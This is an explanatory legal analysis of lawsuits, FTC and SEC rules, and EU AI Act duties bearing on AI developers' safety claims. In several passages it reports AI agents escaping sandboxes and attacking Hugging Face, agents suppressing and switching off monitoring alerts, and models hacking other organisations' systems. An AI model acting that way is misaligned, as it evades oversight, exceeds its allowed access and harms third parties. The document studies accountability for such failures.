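OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it has also admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI therefore does not deny the attack or the gaps in its monitoring. The dispute is about whether it should have foreseen the attack and whether it had misled people beforehand.

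### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage, and told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

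The state calls these assurances misleading because, it says, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state treats this as a sign that the oversight was far from constant.

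Nearly all the disputed assurances are statements of fact or practice, but the opening of the complaint mostly paraphrases them, and the exact wording will matter. A company with large gaps in its monitoring could truthfully say "we monitor our agents" but not "we monitor every agent at all times." The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If any of those agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, the disclosure would raise questions about OpenAI's August claim of "universal monitoring" for the model.

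The state also uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have imagined one. The state would need more specific evidence than these warnings to show that OpenAI knew its own sandbox was weak.

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, under which public officials can act against a public nuisance. SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the opening allegations. The state may still be relying on it as the law that makes OpenAI's conduct "unlawful", because a plaintiff need not name a borrowed law in the caption. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles a breach of SB 53, but the state could equally base the "unlawful" part of its claim on the agents' unauthorised access to other people's computers. In any case, Bonta has good reasons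 to rely on the UCL's ban on deception, since doing so avoids SB 53's good-faith exception and any argument about whether a sandbox failure meets that law's definition of catastrophic risk.

#### What the state wants

Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and civil penalties, and surrender profits gained through the alleged misconduct. NPR's report refers to damages, but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and equitable relief.

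The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of the two named companies committed one violation each time, the penalties would total about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But a court could instead count misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A court that counted OpenAI's assurances in the same way could impose a penalty far above SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

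Court orders might matter more than money. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor its test agents in real time or forbid it from describing its sandboxes as secure without evidence.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying that the company has worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct its models' behaviour. OpenAI cites the technical and independent reports it has published, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

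He is right that the problem is wider than one company. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they should not have. This is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, and it could help OpenAI on the nuisance claim if it can show that its precautions were normal for the field. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading whatever its competitors did. American courts have also long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats caught in a storm responsible for not fitting working radios, although few tugs had them.

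No court had ruled on either of the state's claims by 17 November, so the statements about OpenAI's culture, its policies and the missed signs remain allegations.

### From escaped agents to human attackers

People v. OpenAI is about containment, and the state does not claim that a person used an OpenAI model to attack anyone. How much a ruling would affect catastrophic misuse claims depends on which part of the case succeeds.

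A ruling that OpenAI's assurances broke the UCL would carry over quite easily to other developers' public descriptions of their safety practices. The court would have accepted that such a description is a business practice, and that people are likely to be deceived when it is false. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 is one example. The ruling would help much less with a judgement such as "this model does not cross CB-2", because a court can decide whether monitoring was constant without forming any view about uplift.

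A nuisance ruling would be harder to extend to cases of misuse. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so the damage followed from the company's testing without anyone else's decision. In a misuse case, a criminal would have chosen to attack, and the developer would say that the criminal caused the harm. Bonta seems willing to dispute that defense. When he served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, he said that developers must ensure that their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", whether in testing or in service, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The word "enable" would cover a model that helps a human hacker. The lead paint case gives him some support, since other people had applied the paint, though they were not committing crimes.

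A victory for OpenAI could also affect misuse claims, depending on the grounds. If the judge found that the assurances about research were not addressed to customers, a system card published with a product would still be open to challenge. If the judge found that no reasonable reader takes safety assurances literally, most of what developers publish about misuse would be harder to challenge in this kind of suit.

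### The companies' own warnings as evidence

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought a broader case in the same court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the UCL. The groups accuse the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

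Bonta has to show that OpenAI's reassurances were misleading, whereas the nonprofits rely on the companies' warnings being correct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It argues that the companies are right about the danger, have no reliable way to control their systems and are carrying on anyway.

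The case is closer to catastrophic misuse than Bonta's, because the plaintiffs say the companies have acknowledged that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg's concern about misuse "related to cybersecurity and biorisk". But the incidents they describe are again losses of control, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

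The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Amodei's 25% is a guess about the whole future of AI, so a judge could learn little from it about what Claude or Gemini is likely to do next year. Altman made his remark in the year he helped found OpenAI, long before the company had a product. The companies will presumably call such statements speculation, but that defense could hurt them outside court. If Anthropic told a judge that its warnings were too vague to rely on, critics such as David Sacks would quote it as proof that the company had been exaggerating.

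This use of warnings also discourages developers from speaking candidly in future, because a lawyer who sees an executive's candid remark in a complaint will advise other executives to keep quiet. SB 53's duty to publish would not prevent this, because it does not require anyone to give interviews about catastrophic risk.

#### Can these groups sue?

The nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a summary that Head Topics compiled partly with AI from news reports.

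California law gives the four groups a real chance. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Medical Association said its staff had spent more than 200 hours helping doctors deal with one of the company's policies. California's Supreme Court held that such costs can count as a loss if an organisation incurs them to protect a mission it already had. Money spent on preparing a lawsuit does not count. Each group would therefore need records of work it did in response to the companies' conduct, apart from the lawsuit. A consumer group that paid staff to help victims of AI-driven hacking would have a strong claim. A group that exists to campaign about AI might struggle to show that such a campaign diverted its resources from other work.

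#### Could a judge halt AI development?

The nonprofits want a judge to bar the five companies from further developing their most advanced models. Head Topics reports that the halt would last until safety measures catch up.

In principle, the UCL lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, but the practical difficulties are severe. An order has to be clear enough for the companies to know when they are breaking it, and there is no agreed measure of when safety has caught up. The judge would also have to supervise the research of five large companies, probably for years. California courts can decline to hear UCL claims that would involve them in complicated policy questions better suited to legislators or regulators, and the companies will surely ask the judge to decline this one. They could point out that in September Bonta himself joined other attorneys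 general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models.

A total halt therefore seems very unlikely, even if the plaintiffs prove much of what they allege. An order against one specific practice, such as testing models with strong hacking abilities where they can reach the internet, would be far easier to write and enforce, but it would do less about the danger that worries the plaintiffs most.

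### Florida and the eight-state suits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally and five OpenAI entities. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The state relies only on Florida law and expressly gives up any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

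Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers when it was none of these. Among other statements, the state challenges OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI will probably call both puffery, but its specific assurances to parents look harder to defend.

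Most of the alleged harm is to ChatGPT's own users, through suicide, addiction and bad advice. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters. That allegation is closer to catastrophic misuse because it involves someone using a model to kill others, though with ordinary weapons and on a far smaller scale. A ruling on whether OpenAI shares responsibility for a shooter's crime would affect any later case about a bioterrorist.

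In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause gives the judge a reason not to hurry, though OpenAI can end it at any time. Florida would also have to explain how an order about future models would remedy deceptive advertising of an existing chatbot. The request was still pending in mid-November.

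Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases are mainly about harm to users. They bear on catastrophic misuse only through general questions, such as whether a chatbot's maker is liable for safety promises. But the states have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. As in the nonprofits' case, a judge would need some way to tell when OpenAI had met that condition.

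### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove intent or actual loss.

The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer announced that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with biological weapons but had never measured this, the FTC could call the claim deceptive without establishing the true figure. The developer would have to produce its tests, which outside critics of a system card cannot require. A vague assurance that risk is "low" would be harder to treat as an objective claim.

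The FTC has already applied these rules to a company's safety claims. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of falsely claiming that its AI-powered scanners could detect all weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The schools had bought the scanners to keep weapons out, so the claim plainly mattered to them. The FTC would find it harder to show that ChatGPT's subscribers care whether the model could help someone else build a weapon.

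Exaggerated claims of danger can fit the FTC's test better. The agency has brought several cases against companies that overstated what their AI could do, including one that sold a "robot lawyer". When a developer warns that its model finds software flaws at a frightening rate and then sells the model to security teams, the warning is also a claim about how well the product works. If tests showed that cheaper models did the job equally well, customers who paid more for the developer's model would have lost money. A general warning about extinction makes no such specific claim about a product and would probably fall outside the test.

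The FTC's penalties are weak for a first offence. It can order a company to stop and seek heavy fines if the company disobeys, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed its main way of going straight to court to recover consumers' money. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing and may not lead to a case. The FTC can demand internal documents during an investigation but normally keeps them confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or publishes a report.

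## What does securities law add?

Anthropic sold shares to the US public in November 2026, which made it liable to investors for how it described its own risks. A company describes its business and risks in a registration statement, or S-1, which it files before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that makes a material misstatement in this filing must compensate people who bought the shares, even if the mistake was honest.

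### Liability without intent

Investors who sue under section 11 usually do not have to show that they read the filing. They also do not have to prove that the misstatement caused their loss. If the shares have fallen, the company has to prove that something else caused the fall. Like the UCL, section 11 does not excuse a company's honest mistakes, so a developer could be liable for wrongly stating in its S-1 that a biological filter was running.

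Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, unless they can prove they investigated properly. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Each had a financial reason to question the company about its models, and could ask for records that outside critics cannot get. But bankers are not trained to assess biological risks, and the public does not see their questions or the company's answers.

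Section 11 can also make a company liable for what it leaves out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires a company to disclose the material factors that make its shares risky. Courts decide whether a possible event is material by considering both how likely it is and how large its effects would be, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

Judgements about risk get more protection under Section 11, because *Omnicare* interpreted the section as protecting opinions that are sincere and fairly based. The section is therefore strictest about factual statements and statements about a company's practices.

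Section 11 of the Securities Act covers only the registration statement, and a system card is normally a separate document. Investors can challenge a system card under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, but they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, so it already covers what OpenAI tells its investors.

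### Forecasts in a first offering

Many statements about catastrophic risk are predictions, which US law usually protects. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a listed company's forward-looking statement if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if the people suing cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress wanted companies to share forecasts without fearing a lawsuit every time one turned out wrong.

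Congress excluded IPOs from the 1995 Act's protection for forecasts. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of public forecasts that investors could use to judge a new one, and it has a strong reason to sound optimistic. If Anthropic had written in its S-1 that it expected its safeguards to keep pace with its models, it could not have relied on the Act for that statement, though it could if it put the same sentence in a later annual report.

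Companies in an IPO still have an older defence that judges developed. A court can dismiss a claim about a forecast if the filing warned specifically about what later went wrong, because a reasonable investor would have taken the warning into account. This gives companies a good reason to include many warnings.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing the S-1 on 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. When SEC staff review a draft, they can ask the company to support its claims or describe a risk more fully, but they do not certify the final document. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had judged the document's accuracy.

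Risk factors, the section on what could go wrong, take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mint compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in the S-1 of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and went public in June. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or turned it into a weapon. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports, and the four nonprofits cite this warning in their lawsuit. For a shareholder, a lack of insurance means that the company itself could have to pay victims' claims.

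The filing's statement about weapons matches Anthropic's system cards but is less precise. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. This fits the Mythos 5 card, in which Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 (known weapons) but below CB-2 (new weapons). The filing's statement does not separate the two, so it sounds more alarming and would be harder to prove wrong.

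The documents differ more in tone when they describe safeguards. Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low with Mythos 5's safeguards in place, but it told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Both statements can be true, because an attacker may get past a filter without learning anything that leads to a weapon. Still, a company has reason to stress its safeguards when it launches a product and their weaknesses when it sells shares. Anyone who accused Anthropic of overstating its safeguards elsewhere could use the S-1 to show what the company knew in October.

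*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI's help. The statement does not identify whose AI they used. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic had announced in September that it had blocked attempts to use its own models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. An investor who wanted to know how often criminals use Claude would learn more from that announcement than from the statement in the S-1.

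### When a warning misleads

A company's warning can be false if it describes something as possible when it has already happened. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has allowed two large lawsuits to proceed on this basis.

In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earlier warned investors that such problems could occur. It then told them in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, without mentioning the flaw. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that this could mislead investors, even though Google had already fixed the flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

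Facebook warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the episode had not yet harmed its business, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the warning could mislead anyway, because the company had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case and then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. Other courts may be less strict. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk warnings concern the future and do not describe the present.

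Both Ninth Circuit cases concerned privacy, and investors brought them under the fraud rules, not section 11. But their reasoning applies easily to catastrophic misuse, because it depends only on whether the event a company warned about had already happened. A developer would repeat Facebook's mistake if it warned that terrorists "could" get past its biological filters when it knew that some already had.

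Anthropic seems to have drafted parts of its S-1 with this danger in mind. It wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, and disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. (The hacking was a loss of control, not misuse.)

Anthropic's warning that its safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" is more open to challenge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filters, which Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. An investor could argue that the failure had already happened. If Anthropic had left the filters off deliberately, it could answer that nothing had failed and that the word "incomplete" covered the gap. It could also say it had published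 the facts more than two months before the S-1. That would be a strong defence, because investors cannot recover under section 11 if they knew the truth when they bought, and a judge may think that facts already in the news would not have changed anyone's decision.

A company also has to keep its warnings current until its registration statement takes effect, because section 11 applies to the statement as it stood at that time. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. It would also have had to add any material new evidence about a model's usefulness to bioterrorists. After the IPO, section 11 does not require further updates to the S-1, though Anthropic has to file regular reports under other rules.

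### Exaggerated capability

The SEC has so far pursued AI companies mainly for exaggerating what their technology can do, which it calls "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that a drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on most orders.

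The case involving the most money was against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

None of these cases involved a dangerous capability. They were also fairly simple, because the SEC could compare a claim that software did a job with records of who did it. A claim that a model is far better than its rivals at finding software flaws would be harder to disprove, as Epoch AI's inconclusive review of Mythos Preview shows.

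The cases still matter for developers accused of hyping danger to promote themselves. Mint's report on the S-1 describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. If a developer invented test results showing that its model could break into banks, investors might overpay for the shares and could sue when the fabrication was discovered. An exaggerated warning about human extinction is less likely to lead to a claim, because it would probably lower the share price, and investors who bought at the lower price would not have lost money as a result.

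### What investors could recover

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 980 million of them, raising $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) calls this the largest IPO on record. For each share, section 11 sets damages at

$$\min(\text{price paid},\ 83) - \text{value when the investor sues},$$

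in dollars, with the sale price replacing the value for shares sold before the lawsuit. Suppose the price fell to $70 after Anthropic admitted that the S-1 had misdescribed its biological safeguards. Someone who bought at $83 could claim up to $13 a share. So could someone who paid $111.50 on the first day, because the law ignores anything paid above the offer price. If all 980 million shares qualified, the total would be about $12.7 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. Securities law therefore threatens developers with by far the larger penalty.

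But investors cannot claim anything under section 11 while the shares trade above $83. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to Kiến Thức's *Anthropic lập kỷ lục IPO*. If the price stayed above $83, a false statement about bioweapons could remain in the S-1 for years without costing Anthropic anything.

Section 11 also protects only investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. Tracing shares is easy for anyone who bought directly in the IPO, including the small investors for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Tracing may be very hard for people who bought on the exchange. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of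 their holdings from the first day, so shares from outside the offering may have mixed with the rest almost at once.

The deadline is another problem for claims about rare catastrophes. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the misstatement, or should have, and no later than three years after the offering. If an attack in 2030 showed that the S-1 had been false, investors could no longer sue under section 11. And in a federal case, investors usually cannot demand internal documents until a judge decides their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they have to base it on public information or what insiders tell them.

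### Investors and everyone else

Victims of an attack could not bring these claims unless they also owned shares, and investors' claims would reflect only a small part of the harm. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance that misuse of Claude would bankrupt Anthropic. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised to employees and others, so shareholders' expected loss would be roughly $1.5 billion, or 8 cents on an $83 share. That loss would be the same whether the attack killed a thousand people or a million, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

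The State of AI, a small news site, similarly argued before the S-1 became public that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. It predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of more familiar business risks. Anthropic did so in places, warning, for example, that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

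Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. The passive wording also has a legal advantage. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, which is true if a few people raised them. If it had written "we believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe", investors could have asked whether its leaders believed that and on what basis.

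David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, has a different objection. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety, and he called this a governance problem. Disclosure does little to solve it. Once Anthropic has warned that its safeguards may fail, securities law does not require it to improve them, and the warning makes it harder for investors to complain if the safeguards do fail. Shareholders could not easily force a change either, since the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

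Dario Amodei made a firmer promise on the day trading began. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise was not part of the registration statement, so investors could challenge it only under the fraud rules, by showing that he did not mean it or knew of facts that made it misleading. It is also hard to reconcile with the S-1, which Mowshowitz reads as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

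News coverage of the listing up to 19 November mentions no shareholder suit over the S-1. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes a lawsuit, but it is the one the four nonprofits brought on behalf of the public.

Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed its own confidential draft registration statement in June and may list by early 2027. In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Until OpenAI's registration statement takes effect, section 11 does not apply to anything the company says about its models. When OpenAI publishes the statement, the Ninth Circuit's rulings give it good reason to describe the attack on Hugging Face as something that has already happened.

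## What can European and British authorities do?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand a developer's evidence about catastrophic misuse risk, test the developer's model and fine the developer for a misleading answer. The Commission therefore doesn't have to start from what the company chose to publish, as critics and investors do in many American cases. But the Act does more to stop companies misleading the regulator than to stop them misleading the public. A British government body also tests advanced models, but only with the developers' agreement.

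### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and that the Commission can also add other models to the category. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. The EU rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply, but newer ones get no such delay.

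Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must document how it trained and tested a model, including the test results, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training data, and give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products.

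Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk (summarised in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce its risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect it from cyberattacks. Neither Article requires a public system card or specifically forbids a false one.

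### The Code of Practice

The articles don't specify how a developer should assess risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed, supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), calls for a safety framework from each developer and, for each model, a model report.

In the framework, a developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify its rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's ability or attackers get around its safeguards. It must also show the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the developer assesses whether it has kept to the framework and lists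 any breaches with the reasons for them. Such a list would be useful in a dispute like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI, although the developer still chooses the risk levels.

Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The cyberattack category includes making attacks significantly easier for human criminals, so it covers the human-directed hacking that SB 53 leaves out.

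#### What a model report contains

The model report is much closer to what reviewers have asked for than a typical system card. It must include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with an account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, how they scored it and, where applicable, how it compared with people;
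- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had, and any available reports from the outside testers.

A complete model report would fill several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in system cards, but only for the AI Office. It would not settle what "acceptable" means, because the Code lets developers describe risk in words such as "moderate" instead of probabilities.

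The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it must, without delay, send its justification for releasing the model. Companies must update the report within a reasonable time if something materially undermines that justification. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. SB 53 does not expressly require companies to correct a transparency report in this way.

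Developers also agree to keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, twice as long as SB 53 requires for redacted material. The European records could therefore still exist when someone needs them after a rare catastrophe.

The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to send a first report after learning that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to the news site Euractiv.

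#### Who signed it

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers catastrophic misuse. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the list.

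Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories are not immune either, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking the Code is not automatically illegal, so the Commission would have to connect the broken promise to a duty in the Act. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny makes sense for a company whose model reports are honest, but the AI Office has to examine the reports to know whether they are.

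### From a question to a recall

If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model could not help a team build a new biological weapon, it would normally start by asking for the evidence. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. This could include test logs, red-teaming notes and drafts of the risk assessment. The developer must answer by a set deadline. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

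If the developer's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, especially after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It could therefore repeat a developer's automated tests with better prompts or a larger budget. Repeating a trial with human participants would take much longer, and the model might be out of date by the time the results came in.

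Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article calls these demands "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess misuse risk. If a developer assessed biological risks poorly, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would probably have to evaluate the model before it could demand better safeguards.

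A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This may be the quickest way to fix a safeguard, but it would leave undecided whether the developer's earlier statements were false.

### What a misleading answer can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", ignoring a request, refusing access to a model and breaking the Act's other relevant rules. Because this covers "incomplete" information, a developer that sent the AI Office only its reassuring results could not defend itself by pointing out that each one was accurate.

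The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In practice this is similar to SB 53's good-faith exception, because an honest and careful mistake should not lead to a fine under either law.

It is less clear whether this rule covers a false model report that a developer sends under the Code without a formal request. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so a developer could argue that the rule applies only to answers to those requests. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same information, because a developer that repeated the false claim in its answer would clearly risk a fine.

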